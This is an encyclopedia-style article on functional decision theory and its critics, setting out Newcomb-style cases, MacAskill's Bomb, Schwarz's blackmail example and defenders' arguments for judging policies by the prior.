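# Counterexamples to functional decision theory and how they are assessed

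## What functional decision theory says and what would count against it

Decision theory studies how an agent ought to choose when she does not know what her choice will lead to. Most decision theorists agree that a rational agent picks the option with the highest expected utility. They disagree about how to calculate expected utility when somebody has predicted the agent's choice in advance, or when the choice is a symptom of something she cannot change. Yudkowsky and Soares, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed functional decision theory (FDT) in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) as a rival to the two established theories, causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT). Critics have replied largely with counterexamples, imagined situations in which an agent who followed FDT would do something that looks plainly foolish, or in which nobody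 can tell what she would do. Many of these cases also bear on an older relative of FDT, updateless decision theory (UDT).

### Expected utility and Newcomb's problem

Utility is a number that represents how good the agent considers an outcome. To find the expected utility of an act, the agent lists the states the world might be in, works out what the act would lead to in each, and averages the utilities of those outcomes, weighting each by the probability of its state. If dollars measure utility, as they do in all the cases below, a lottery ticket with a one in four chance of $100 has an expected utility of 25. In the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz adds that the states must be independent of the acts. The rival theories differ over what "independent" should mean.

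The standard test is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor with a good record examined her. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected her to one-box, and left that box empty if it expected her to two-box. Nothing she does now can change the contents.

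| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The case for one-boxing is that people who take one box usually leave with a million dollars, while people who take both usually leave with a thousand. The case for two-boxing is that the million is already in the box or it isn't, and in either case taking both boxes pays $1,000 more, as the table shows.

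A follower of EDT judges an act by how good an outcome she should expect, given that she does it. A follower of CDT counts only what the act would cause. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) calculates what each act is worth under both theories, with R as the probability that the predictor is right. For EDT, one-boxing is worth R × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000. With R at 0.9, that is $900,000 against $101,000. The two amounts are equal when R is 0.5005, so a follower of EDT should take one box whenever R is higher than that, which is only slightly better than a coin toss. For CDT, the predictor's accuracy makes no difference, because whatever probability q the agent gives to the box being full, one-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more.

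People's intuitions may not follow these calculations so closely. Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60 percent of the time. Neal, who also defends two-boxing when the predictor works from statistics about kinds of people, thinks many would still take only one. The calculations also require R to be the agent's own probability after she has taken into account everything she knows about herself. Suppose she knows that the predictor relied only on her being a philosophy graduate student, and that nearly all such students take both boxes. Then she can work out before choosing that the opaque box is empty, and her choice gives her no further evidence about what it contains.

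### Three formulas

Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, write the three theories as variations on one formula. Let a be an act, s a state of the world, o[a, s] the outcome of that act in that state, u the utility of the outcome, and P the agent's probabilities. Each version of the formula is a sum over all the states, and the agent should choose the act with the largest total.

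EDT: U(a) = Σ P(s | a) u(o[a, s])

CDT: U(a) = Σ P(s | do(Act = a)) u(o[a, s])

FDT: U(a) = Σ P(s | do(FDT(P, G) = a)) u(o[a, s])

Only the probability term differs. In the EDT formula it is the ordinary conditional probability of the state given the act, so an agent who follows EDT doesn't need to know what causes what. If one-boxers usually find the box full, then the box is probably full given that she one-boxes, and she can use that probability to calculate expected utility.

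A follower of CDT also needs a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to their effects. For Newcomb's problem, she draws arrows from her predisposition (the sort of chooser she was when the predictor examined her) to her act and to the prediction. Another arrow goes from the prediction to the contents of the box. The act and the contents together determine her payoff, and no arrow connects the act to the contents.

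The term "do" stands for an intervention on such a graph. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, explains it through the equations behind the arrows. Each variable has an equation that gives its value in terms of its direct causes and any background factors the graph omits. To intervene on a variable, one deletes its equation and substitutes a fixed value for the variable in the other equations. Its effects may then change, but its causes stay the same. So when the agent supposes that she one-boxes, she deletes the equation that ties her act to her predisposition. The prediction and the contents of the box stay the same, so the probability of a full box is q under both acts, and two-boxing has an expected payoff $1,000 higher.

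A follower of FDT draws a different graph. She replaces the predisposition with a node for FDT(P, G), the output of her own decision procedure when it runs on her probabilities P and her graph G. Arrows run from that node to her act and to the prediction, because a reliable predictor must somehow have tracked what the procedure would output. When she intervenes on that node, the act and the prediction change together. If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, the expected payoff is $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. EDT gives the same two figures, but it relies on a correlation that its followers need not explain.

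Levinstein and Soares summarize the instruction as "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action". They caution that FDT is still a theory about which act to perform. The agent imagines her procedure giving a different output in order to compare acts, not to choose which procedure to have. All three theories agree whenever the act causes everything that correlates with it, as it does in most of ordinary life.

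### Subjunctive dependence

The arrow from the procedure to the prediction needs some defence because the prediction came first. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor's model of her to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. If one displays 7336, so will the other, barring a fault, although neither affects the other. The calculators don't need a shared history, since a distant species that discovered arithmetic independently could build one that agreed with ours. When two physical systems compute the same function, Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation subjunctive dependence, meaning that both would behave differently if the function had a different output.

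"Functional Decision Theory: A New Theory of Instrumental Rationality" treats causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence. For example, a scribe in Paris who copies down what a calculator displays would write something else if the display were different. Mere correlation does not count as subjunctive dependence. If the calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one for Paris would not have changed the color of the one in Tokyo. The paper defines FDT as using subjunctive dependence where CDT uses causal dependence.

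A prisoner's dilemma against a psychological twin shows the relation most clearly. Two agents who reason in exactly the same way sit in separate rooms. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A follower of CDT reasons that she cannot affect her twin and that defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the twin does, so she defects. Her twin does the same, and each gets $1,000. A follower of FDT reasons that her twin will reach whatever conclusion she reaches, so she cooperates. Yudkowsky and Soares think of the predictor's model of the agent in Newcomb's problem as such a twin.

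A predictor's accuracy alone does not make its prediction depend on the agent's decision procedure. Levinstein and Soares imagine a predictor who judges only by eye colour, in a world where 99 percent of blue-eyed people take both boxes. A blue-eyed follower of FDT who knows this will two-box, because the prediction would have been the same whatever her procedure's output. They also concede that the theory is unfinished. A fixed function cannot give a different output, so the agent has to reason from an impossible supposition, or counterpossible, and nobody has a full theory of how to do that. There is also no settled measure of how similar two procedures must be for their outputs to vary together.

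### Updateless decision theory

Wei Dai (2009) set out the idea that became UDT in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Dai treats the agent as an algorithm that takes everything she remembers and perceives as input and returns an output. He treats the universe as a larger program that runs this algorithm, perhaps more than once, for example in the agent's head and again in a predictor's simulation. The agent considers how the larger program would run if her algorithm returned one output or another on the input she has, and picks the output whose results she prefers.

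Dai leaves out the usual step of revising probabilities. An ordinary Bayesian discards the possibilities that an observation excludes and scales up the probabilities of the rest. Dai's agent keeps using her prior, the probabilities she held before she observed anything.

Dai's first example is counterfactual mugging. An agent has $100, and someone tosses a fair coin. On heads, a predictor asks her for the $100. On tails, the predictor gives her $10,000, but only if she would have paid on heads. Suppose the coin lands heads. An agent who updates on that sees nothing to gain by paying. But judged by the probabilities before the toss, and with a predictor who never errs, an agent who would pay has equal chances of ending with $0 or $10,100, an average of $5,050, while one who would refuse ends with $100 either way. A follower of UDT goes by these averages and therefore pays.

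She still takes evidence into account. In another of Dai's examples, an urn holds five red and five white balls, and before each draw the agent must state the probability that the next ball is red. The best rule she could pick in advance is to state the share of red balls among those still in the urn, as an ordinary Bayesian would. The two approaches can give different answers when what happens in one branch of the scenario depends on what the agent would do in another.

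A rule that assigns an act to each observation the agent might make is called a policy. Dai's first version of the theory still settled the act for one observation at a time, and *Updateless Decision Theory*, an article on the LessWrong wiki, records that Dai later found cases where this leads to failures of coordination. Suppose someone copies an agent, numbers the copies 1 and 2, and pays both of them if they name different letters. "Say A if you are number 1 and B if you are number 2" is an obviously good policy. A copy who thinks only about what to say as number 1 has no ground for preferring either letter. The repaired version chooses whole policies, and McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the formula:

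EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) U(E)

Here f is a policy, E is a possible course of events, U(E) is its utility, and M(f, E) is the weight the agent gives to E supposing she implements f. She finds the policy with the highest total without looking at any input. When an input arrives, she does whatever that policy assigns to it.

The difference between FDT and UDT is partly one of labels. In a comment on the philosopher William MacAskill's essay *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the decision theorist Abram Demski said he understood FDT as an umbrella term for a family of theories, vague partly by design, and UDT as the more concrete statement of what matters in the dispute. On that reading, the claim that UDT gets the most utility means that its policy has the highest expected value by the agent's own prior. Yudkowsky and Soares mention in a footnote that their preferred version of FDT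 also ranges over policies, though they say this makes no difference in their paper. Some substantive disagreement remains. The wiki article quotes Soares as saying that Dai does not endorse FDT's reliance on causal graphs and that Dai hopes for something nearer to EDT, in which the agent conditions on probabilities that also cover unsettled questions of logic.

### Transparent boxes and the smoking lesion

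Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes sets FDT apart from both older theories. Yudkowsky and Soares take their version from Gary Drescher. The agent can see into both boxes. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the second box if and only if it expected her to leave the $1,000 behind upon seeing both boxes full. She sees that both are full. Given what she sees, two-boxing pays $1,001,000 and one-boxing pays $1,000,000, so followers of CDT and EDT take both.

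A follower of FDT who sees both boxes full leaves the $1,000. An observation changes the node on which she intervenes, but she still considers the possibilities it excludes. Here the node is the output of her procedure on the observation "both boxes full". If the output is "one box" and the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, she gets the million in 99 cases out of 100. In the remaining case she sees an empty box and takes the $1,000, so she averages $990,010. If the output is "two boxes", she sees the million only when the predictor errs, and she averages $11,000. A follower of UDT reaches the same act by comparing policies.

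Many decision theorists regard taking only one box as a mistake. Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, holds that it is rational to take both boxes, since doing so guarantees the agent $1,000 more. Schwarz grants that almost all the one-boxers leave with $1 million and most of the two-boxers with $1,000, but does not think this settles who chose rationally.

The smoking lesion, by contrast, was long the standard objection to EDT. In its imaginary world, a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking, but smoking does not cause cancer. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, 99 percent of people with the lesion get a fatal cancer, compared with 1 percent of those without it. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000. As far as Neal is aware, everyone accepts that the agent should smoke.

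Sjölander draws the causal diagram with arrows from the lesion to smoking and to cancer, and also allows an arrow from smoking to cancer, which the usual version of the story omits. Conditioning on smoking means comparing people who smoke with people who do not, and the smokers have the lesion more often. A follower of EDT who reasons in this simple way abstains, because smoking would be bad news about her health. Intervening on smoking means comparing what would happen if everybody in the population smoked with what would happen if nobody did. In the usual version the cancer rate is the same in both cases, so a follower of CDT smokes.

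Defenders of EDT reply with the tickle defence. If the lesion works by giving people a craving, the agent can notice the craving before she decides. The craving is already evidence that she has the lesion, and smoking adds no further evidence, so smoking is permissible under EDT. Neal suspects that this argument is an afterthought, and that most people reach that verdict by thinking about causes.

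A follower of FDT smokes too, since the cancer does not depend on the output of her decision procedure. The details are awkward because the lesion changes what the agent likes, so Yudkowsky and Soares have to suppose that she has one of two sets of preferences and cannot tell which. For the version that enjoys smoking, smoking is then better by p × $1,000, where p is the probability that she has the lesion. They also point out that nobody would smoke in a population of EDT followers, so there would be no correlation between smoking and cancer. They call the problem "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers abandon it.

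Levinstein and Soares therefore separate FDT from EDT with another case, XOR Blackmail, which is immune to the tickle defence. An agent has heard a rumour of termites in her house, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor who knows whether the rumour is true sends her a letter only if either there are no termites and she will pay $1,000 on receiving it, or there are termites and she will not pay. Once the letter arrives, paying would prove that there are no termites, so a follower of EDT pays. Followers of CDT and FDT refuse, because paying does not affect whether there are termites.

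### What a counterexample consists of

A counterexample to one of these theories consists of a case, a derivation of what the theory recommends in it, and a contrary verdict about what the agent ought to do. MacAskill's Bomb is an example. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion times, predicted that she would take Right, so he put the bomb in Left and wrote a note explaining this. FDT recommends Left, for much the same reason as in the case of transparent boxes. If her procedure were to output "Left", the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen it and not have put a bomb there, and she would save $100. The contrary verdict is that she should take Right, because she knows there is a bomb in Left.

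Sometimes critics object that nobody has shown how FDT reaches its recommendation. If nobody can say whether a prediction depends on the agent's procedure, nobody can say what FDT recommends, and MacAskill calls the theory a "promissory note" for this reason. This objection doesn't depend on which act is right, so a defender cannot answer it by arguing about intuitions.

When a critic does offer a derivation, a defender may reject it. Levinstein and Soares do this with Murder Lesion, a case in which a brain lesion makes people more inclined to shoot a tyrant and also makes them miss. A critic might draw an arrow from the lesion to the agent's decision procedure and derive FDT's recommendation from that graph. Levinstein and Soares object that FDT(P, G) is a fixed function, so a lesion cannot change its output. The lesion must affect the agent in some other way, which the case description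 doesn't specify, and the recommendation depends on how one fills that gap. This kind of reply can completely defeat a counterexample, but it has some drawback for the theory, because a recommendation that depends on unstated details gives the agent less guidance than she may want.

A defender of FDT may instead accept that the theory makes the recommendation in question but deny that the recommendation is wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares respond this way to the transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem. They admit that the extra $1,000 is somewhat tempting, but hold that one-boxing is still right because followers of FDT will almost always see a full box, while followers of the other theories will almost always see an empty one. Whether this is the right comparison is disputed.

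One can also reject the case as incoherent or irrelevant. Neal raises a coherence problem for some versions of the transparent boxes. Someone who would take both boxes if she saw the million, but only one if she saw the second box empty, would make any prediction of her choice false. Drescher's rule avoids this because the predictor has to forecast only what she would do if she saw both boxes full. Demski asks, more generally, that anyone who states a decision problem have in mind a definite way for agents to end up in it.

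Yudkowsky and Soares describe a predictor who rewards only those agents whose rule is to choose whichever option comes first in the alphabet. Nobody would take this as a reason to choose alphabetically. By the same reasoning, a case in which agents were punished for following FDT, whatever they did, would be no evidence against the theory. Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem "fair" only if the outcome depends solely on how the agent behaves.

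Some of these replies cannot be combined. A defender can either maintain that FDT recommends Right in Bomb, which leaves no need to defend Left, or accept that FDT recommends Left and argue that Left is rational. FDT is also a family of theories, and a reply may save one version but not another, so a critic has to specify which version the counterexample is meant to refute.

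## The critics' case that the theory recommends acts known to be worse

The critics' main objection to FDT's verdicts is that a follower of the theory will sometimes take an option while knowing that another would leave her better off. She does so because of what would have happened in circumstances that she knows are not hers. MacAskill and Schwarz each constructed a case to illustrate this.

### Bomb

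In Bomb, the agent can see a live bomb in Left and would have to pay $100 to take Right. In MacAskill's full version, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, she will certainly burn slowly to death if she takes Left. The predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion times, ran a simulation of her, then put a bomb in Left if the simulation took Right and nothing there if it took Left.

MacAskill adds that she is the last person in the universe, has a happy life, and will never meet another agent or face another predicted choice. These details remove the usual reasons for accepting a loss on principle, since she has no reputation to protect and no later predictor will reward her for having taken Left.

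| | Bomb in Left | Left empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take Left | Burns to death | Pays nothing |
| Take Right | Pays $100 | Pays $100 |

To derive FDT's recommendation, the critics reason as Yudkowsky and Soares do about the transparent boxes. The agent asks what would follow if her decision procedure, on seeing a bomb in Left, output "Left" or "Right". The simulation ran the same procedure, so she supposes that its output would change with hers. (This assumes that the simulation also saw a bomb, which MacAskill does not specify. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, a 2026 post by an FDT sympathiser, restates the case so that the prediction is explicitly about what she would do on seeing the bomb.) If the output is "Right", the predictor foresaw it and planted the bomb, and she pays $100. If the output is "Left", he almost certainly foresaw that too and left the box empty,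 so she takes it and pays nothing. She finds a bomb there and burns only if he made a mistake.

Let D be the sum of money whose loss would be as bad for her as burning to death. Right costs her about $100, while Left costs her D divided by 10²⁴ on average, so Left is better unless D exceeds 10²⁶ dollars. An agent who dreads burning more than that would take Right under FDT as well, but a critic could then replace the bomb with something less terrible, and FDT would again favor Left.

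Followers of CDT and EDT both take Right, because once they see the bomb they stop considering the case in which Left is empty, whereas a follower of FDT still considers it. Yudkowsky and Soares openly accept this in a passage that MacAskill quotes. Their agent picks the act whose hypothetical has the higher expected utility, even if that means "achieving low utility in the world corresponding to her actual ...".

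### Guaranteed Payoffs

MacAskill also offers a general principle, Guaranteed Payoffs, that taking Left violates. Under this principle, an agent who is certain which state of the world she is in and how much utility each act would bring her should take the act that brings the most. The rationale is that expected utility is a way of dealing with uncertainty, so an agent who knows every payoff can choose without first settling which theory of expected utility is right.

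CDT and EDT both satisfy Guaranteed Payoffs, because when all the probability is on one state, their formulas reduce to comparing the acts' outcomes in that state. The principle does not apply to the original Newcomb's problem, where the agent cannot see into the opaque box, so a one-boxer can accept it. It does apply when both boxes are transparent, and it then requires the agent to take both. MacAskill allows that much more work might solve some of FDT's other problems, but he holds that no version of the theory could satisfy Guaranteed Payoffs, which he regards as about as basic a requirement as there is for a decision theory.

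One might object that nobody is ever certain of an empirical fact. A careful Bayesian would leave some small probability that the bomb is a dummy or that she is misperceiving it, so the principle would never apply. MacAskill has two answers. First, whether she can be certain depends on what counts as evidence. If "there is a bomb in Left" is part of the agent's evidence, she gives it probability 1, because any proposition has probability 1 given itself. Second, one could write a very similar principle for agents who are only nearly certain.

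The second answer, a principle for nearly certain agents, complicates the comparison with EDT because it would count against EDT as well as FDT. Suppose that one person in a billion would seem to see a bomb in Left when the box was empty. Given that she takes Left, a follower of EDT should believe either that the predictor has made his one error in a trillion trillion or that she is the one person in a billion who misperceives an empty box. The second is vastly more likely, so the bomb is probably not there given that she takes Left, and she takes Left to save $100. EDT recommends Right only if she is certain of what she sees, or so close to certain that the predictor's error is a serious alternative explanation. MacAskill's first answer avoids this problem because it allows the stipulation that the agent is certain.

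### Blackmail

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz describes an agent who has committed an indiscretion that would ruin her if it became public. She can prevent this by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer is extremely reliable at predicting how people will react, but not infallible, so even a follower of FDT may face this choice. The agent is also rationally certain that she will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing would not deter anybody.

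Schwarz thinks the blackmail victim should obviously pay. A follower of FDT refuses, reasoning that if her decision procedure output "refuse", the blackmailer would probably have foreseen it and left her alone.

How reliable the blackmailer must be for FDT to recommend refusing depends on the stakes. Suppose ruin is as bad for the victim as losing $1,000,000, and the blackmailer makes his demand only if he predicts that she will pay. Let e be the probability that he errs. If her procedure outputs "pay", she loses $1 with probability 1 − e. If it outputs "refuse", she loses $1,000,000 with probability e. Refusing has the smaller expected loss only if e is below about one in a million. A commenter named James objected in 2022 that, with a fallible blackmailer, FDT does recommend paying a small enough demand. Schwarz agreed that it may, depending on how fallible the blackmailer is, but pointed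 out that the case only requires a highly but not perfectly reliable blackmailer for whom FDT recommends refusing. With the figures above, any error rate above zero and below about one in a million meets that requirement.

Schwarz objects that the agent is weighing an outcome she cannot have, since "not being blackmailed isn't on the table." She can pay or refuse, but the blackmailer has already made his demand. In a 2020 reply to another reader, Schwarz made the more general point that how a situation came about is usually irrelevant to which choice in it is right. The reasoning is also odd because it judges refusing almost entirely by scenarios in which the agent does not refuse. A follower of FDT favors refusing because she would then probably never have received the demand, but without a demand she would have had nothing to refuse.

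A reader who signs as D suggested a more everyday example, which Schwarz then revised. Alice reads the paper on FDT and works out that, if she gave Fred $20 and later asked for $9 back, FDT would recommend that Fred return it. This amuses her so much that on Monday she gives him $20 instead of the $10 she would otherwise have given. On Friday she explains all this and asks for the $9. If Fred follows FDT, he compares getting $20 and returning $9, which leaves him $11, to getting only $10. So he returns the $9, although the $20 is already his and nothing will happen to him if he keeps it.

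### Knowing how things stand

The agent in Bomb, the blackmailer's victim and Fred all know what situation they are in, and following FDT doesn't require them to forget it. Yudkowsky and Soares insist that a hypothetical is a tool for comparing acts, not a belief about the world. Their agent doesn't think that her choice sends a signal into the past, and in Bomb she would agree that there is a bomb in Left. The critics deny that situations she knows she is not in should count in her decision. Because the payoffs are known in all three cases, FDT's recommendation violates Guaranteed Payoffs in each, though Schwarz argues against FDT without appealing to any such principle.

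MacAskill considers FDT's recommendation in Bomb much less plausible than even the worst recommendations of CDT or EDT. CDT's followers tend to leave Newcomb's problem with only $1,000, which is the usual complaint about the theory. But a two-boxer does not know what is in the opaque box when she chooses, and whatever is in it, she gets $1,000 more by taking both. Schwarz goes further, saying he is not aware of any case in which CDT, properly spelled out, gives a problematic verdict.

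The comparison with EDT is closer. In XOR Blackmail, a follower of EDT pays the letter's sender $1,000, though she can work out that refusing would leave her $1,000 richer whether or not she has termites. To that extent she too knowingly throws money away. But she doesn't yet know whether she has termites, and she pays because paying would be good news about that. The agent in Bomb has nothing left to learn, and she loses far more, giving up a happy life to save $100.

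### The objection restated in 2026

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog took up the objection again in June 2026, in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*. Much of the essay argues that FDT is too vague to recommend anything, so it uses Bomb only to support a conditional claim that if FDT recommends what its defenders say, some of those recommendations are absurd. In the section on Bomb, the blogger asks whether you should light yourself on fire for no benefit.

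Some defenders had told Bentham's Bulldog that "for no benefit" is a loaded phrase, because an agent does benefit from having a procedure that outputs "Left". Bentham's Bulldog replies that when she acts she has no uncertainty about the world and knows that taking Left will bring her nothing good, and that it makes no difference how unlikely she was to end up there. One reader on LessWrong answered that this reply assumes CDT, and that the same argument would support two-boxing in Newcomb's problem. That objection isn't quite right, because a follower of EDT can one-box in Newcomb's problem and still take Right in Bomb, provided she is certain of what she sees. But the argument does assume that the agent should judge her options by what she knows now, and defenders who judge a policy by the odds before she saw anything reject that assumption.

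The essay also describes a case in which everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor simulates each sleeper to find out whether, thirty years after waking, she would painfully cut off her own leg for no benefit. He is right 99.9 percent of the time, and he wakes only those who he predicts would do it. Thirty years after waking, an agent has to decide. If she follows FDT and values being awake even slightly more than keeping her leg, she cuts it off. Bentham's Bulldog finds this crazy because the agent is already awake, and nothing she does to her leg can make that more likely.

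In Bomb, a defender can reply that followers of FDT almost never see a bomb, so the horrible outcome almost never happens to them. That reply is unavailable in this case, because nearly every follower of FDT wakes up and later loses a leg. The defender can still point out that agents who would keep their legs nearly always stay asleep. The case is closer to the transparent boxes than to Bomb, since the agent has already received a large benefit and still faces a painful loss.

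Another common defence is that the agent cannot tell whether she is the real person or the predictor's simulation, so her choice might still affect what goes into the box. Bentham's Bulldog gives two replies. The first is that we can stipulate that the simulation is not conscious. The agent knows that she is conscious, so she can rule out being the simulation. The second is that decision theory usually assumes a self-interested agent, who would have no reason to care what happened to the person outside if she were the simulation. A reader objected to the first reply that if the agent can notice such a difference, it may influence her decision, and then the simulation is not a good predictor of her. The second reply applies only to agents who are selfish in this narrow way, and the same reader denied being selfish in that way.

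The objection is to the act of taking Left, not to being the kind of agent who takes it. In an earlier exchange with Heighn, a defender of FDT, the same blogger wrote in *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* that nobody disputes that one-boxers are better off on average. The 2026 essay makes much the same point about a blackmailer who demands $100 and approaches only people he predicts will pay. It argues that it is better to be someone who wouldn't pay, but that once the demand has come, the rational act is to pay. On this view, decision theory is about which acts are rational, while which dispositions are good to have and how to program an AI are separate questions.

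The essay also appeals to expert opinion. Bentham's Bulldog first counted Levinstein, who co-wrote *Cheating Death in Damascus*, as a follower of FDT, then corrected this and, without citing a survey, put the number of academic decision theorists who accept the theory at "literally zero". A reader, who also cited no survey, replied that many of the most accomplished philosophers now do some of their work outside universities, including at AI companies, and that a significant share of them accept some version of FDT.

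*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, which appeared the following month, describes the debate as an impasse between deeply held intuitions. Guaranteed Payoffs doesn't resolve it, because anyone prepared to take Left has already rejected that principle. Schwarz calls FDT's recommendations "insane" but conceded in 2018 that this is "not much of an objection". He thinks not paying the $1 is insane, Yudkowsky and Soares think paying is irrational, and neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

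## The defenders' case that the policy should be judged by the prior

Defenders of FDT support their intuition about Bomb with a standard precise enough to calculate with, by which taking Left is the better choice. Demski set it out in comments on MacAskill's essay, mostly in terms of UDT, because UDT handles Bomb without a theory of what would follow if a fixed function gave another output. A follower of UDT picks the policy with the highest expected value under the prior. Demski doesn't find the recommendation to take Left bizarre, because that policy is optimal according to the probabilities MacAskill used to describe the problem.

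### Judging a bet after the dice have fallen

MacAskill describes Bomb from the point of view of an agent who has already seen the bomb. But he also gives the predictor's failure rate, which makes sense only if other outcomes were possible. Demski thinks a defender may therefore insist on counting those outcomes at their stated odds. The agent who takes Left and burns is then like a gambler who took a bet at a trillion trillion to one in her favor and lost. She was right to take the bet, even though she now knows she lost.

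In another comment on the essay, Vaniver, who edited *Cheating Death in Damascus*, similarly compared criticizing FDT for its result in Bomb to calling people morons for boarding a plane that later crashed. Heighn takes up the analogy in *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021), noting that out of a trillion trillion agents who would take Left, all but one find the box empty and keep their $100.

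Both comparisons are incomplete because the gambler and the passengers committed themselves before the bad outcome, whereas the agent in Bomb can still take Right after she sees the bomb. She is more like a gambler who can still withdraw her stake after seeing the dice.

Another of Vaniver's examples has this feature. A good predictor offers an agent a bet on a fair coin, say $200 if she wins against $100 if she loses. Whoever loses may back out after the toss, but if the agent wins, the predictor pays only if it predicts that she would have paid after losing. If she loses, Guaranteed Payoffs requires her to back out, but an agent who would do that never collects a win either, so the bet is worth nothing to her. An agent who pays her losses makes $50 on average. A critic can still object that the payment itself gains her nothing. Vaniver concedes that moving from considering only the effects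 of one's choice to considering everything needs a justification, and that the case for it has not been as compelling as it should be.

Demski's own justification is that a decision problem must specify how agents are put into it. Demski calls this the "construction" and judges agents by how well they do under it. In Bomb, a predictor examines each agent, errs at the stated rate, and either plants a bomb or doesn't. Agents who would take Left nearly always leave unharmed with their money, and agents who would take Right pay $100. For some other problems the construction fails because an agent with a certain policy could never end up in the situation described. Demski thinks this can count in the policy's favor, since the policy has made a bad situation impossible.

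It follows that two agents with the same options and the same knowledge of each option's outcome may have to act differently. If MacAskill had said only that Left means certain death and Right costs $100, followers of CDT and EDT would have treated the problem the same way as Bomb. Demski accepts that for a follower of FDT it would be a radically different problem. Schwarz would reject the rule for this reason, since he holds that the right choice in a situation usually doesn't depend on how the situation came about.

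DiGiovanni argues in *Against dynamic consistency* that, when the boxes are transparent, one-boxing is the policy that makes the most money only from the perspective of someone uncertain what they contain. The agent who sees the contents no longer has that perspective, so judging her choice from it assumes what the defender set out to prove. This objection is correct as far as it goes, but Demski's main claim is only that FDT's choice is optimal by a well-defined standard, even if a critic prefers a different one.

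A commenter on *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* suggested that the two sides misunderstand each other because most readers assume that the situation in a thought experiment is real. For an agent who would take Left, the commenter argued, the scene with the bomb is almost entirely imagined by the predictor. Seeing a bomb doesn't prove that there is one, because a predictor can work out how the agent's procedure would respond to that sight even if it never occurs. Another reader found this incoherent, since whatever is happening to an agent is real by definition. The argument also drops MacAskill's stipulation that the agent is certain of her situation.

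### Always Left and always Right

The calculation for Bomb is simple if the agent chooses between always taking Left and always taking Right, whatever she sees. (Policies that depend on the bomb or the note require a fuller account of what the predictor forecasts.) Let D again be the sum of money whose loss would be as bad for her as burning to death.

| | Predictor is right (probability 1 − 10⁻²⁴) | Predictor errs (probability 10⁻²⁴) | Expected cost |
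|---|---|---|---|
| Always Left | Empty box, pays nothing | Burns to death | 10⁻²⁴ × D |
| Always Right | Pays $100 | Pays $100 | $100 |

Always Left is better if D is less than $10²⁶. A follower of FDT reaches the same threshold when she reasons after seeing the bomb, but comparing the two policies at known odds doesn't require her to suppose anything impossible.

D expresses in dollars how much worse burning is than losing $100, though nobody could actually pay $10²⁶. At that threshold, burning is 10²⁴ times as bad as losing $100. Most people's choices suggest a much lower figure. Someone who would accept a one-in-a-million risk of burning to death for $1,000 has a D of at most $1 billion, so always taking Left would cost her at most a millionth of a billionth of a dollar on average. This assumes that she weighs risks in proportion to their probability, as expected utility theory requires.

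An agent might refuse to put any finite price on her life. Always Left would then have an infinite expected cost, and she would take Right. But she would also have to turn down any amount of money that came with any added risk of death, so she couldn't cross a road to collect $100.

The extreme numbers may also distort people's judgment. One commenter on MacAskill's essay imagined a button that pays $100 but has a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning the person who presses it to death. The commenter thought most people wouldn't press it, even though no predictor is involved. The commenter suggested replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and, optionally, letting the predictor err more often. If it errs once in a hundred times, always taking Left costs $10 on average and always taking Right costs $100, and nobody has to assign a dollar value to death. Critics can still object that FDT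 tells an agent to take Left even when she sees that Left will cost her $1,000 and Right only $100. But that verdict is less shocking, which suggests that Bomb is persuasive partly because the agent burns to death.

### Plans in a game tree

Demski points out that the same recommendation follows from a standard model in game theory. *Single player extensive-form games as a model of UDT* (cousin_it, 2014) describes the model. A single-player extensive-form game is a tree of possible events. Play starts at the root and ends at a leaf, which has a utility. At some nodes chance picks the branch, with fixed probabilities, and at others the player does. The player's nodes are grouped into information sets. She knows which set she is in but not which node, so she has to follow the same rule at every node in the set. The solution is the strategy with the highest expected utility, calculated from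 the root.

To draw Bomb as such a tree, suppose that the predictor's simulation also sees a bomb. The simulation chooses first, then chance determines whether the predictor errs, and then the real agent finds a bomb or an empty box. The simulation and an agent who finds a bomb observe the same thing, so their nodes belong to one information set and one instruction covers both. If that instruction is "Left", the real agent almost always finds an empty box.

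Game theorists often also require subgame-optimality, which means that the rest of the plan must be the best one from each later point in the game. Demski says that the CDT recommendation amounts to imposing this requirement, and that dropping it leaves UDT. In an ordinary game for one player who forgets nothing, dropping it changes little, since a plan that is best from the root is also best from every point it has some chance of reaching. But when a single instruction takes effect in two places, the best plan from the root can differ from the best plan from a later point. Left is better from the root, but Right is obviously better from the node where the real agent faces the bomb.

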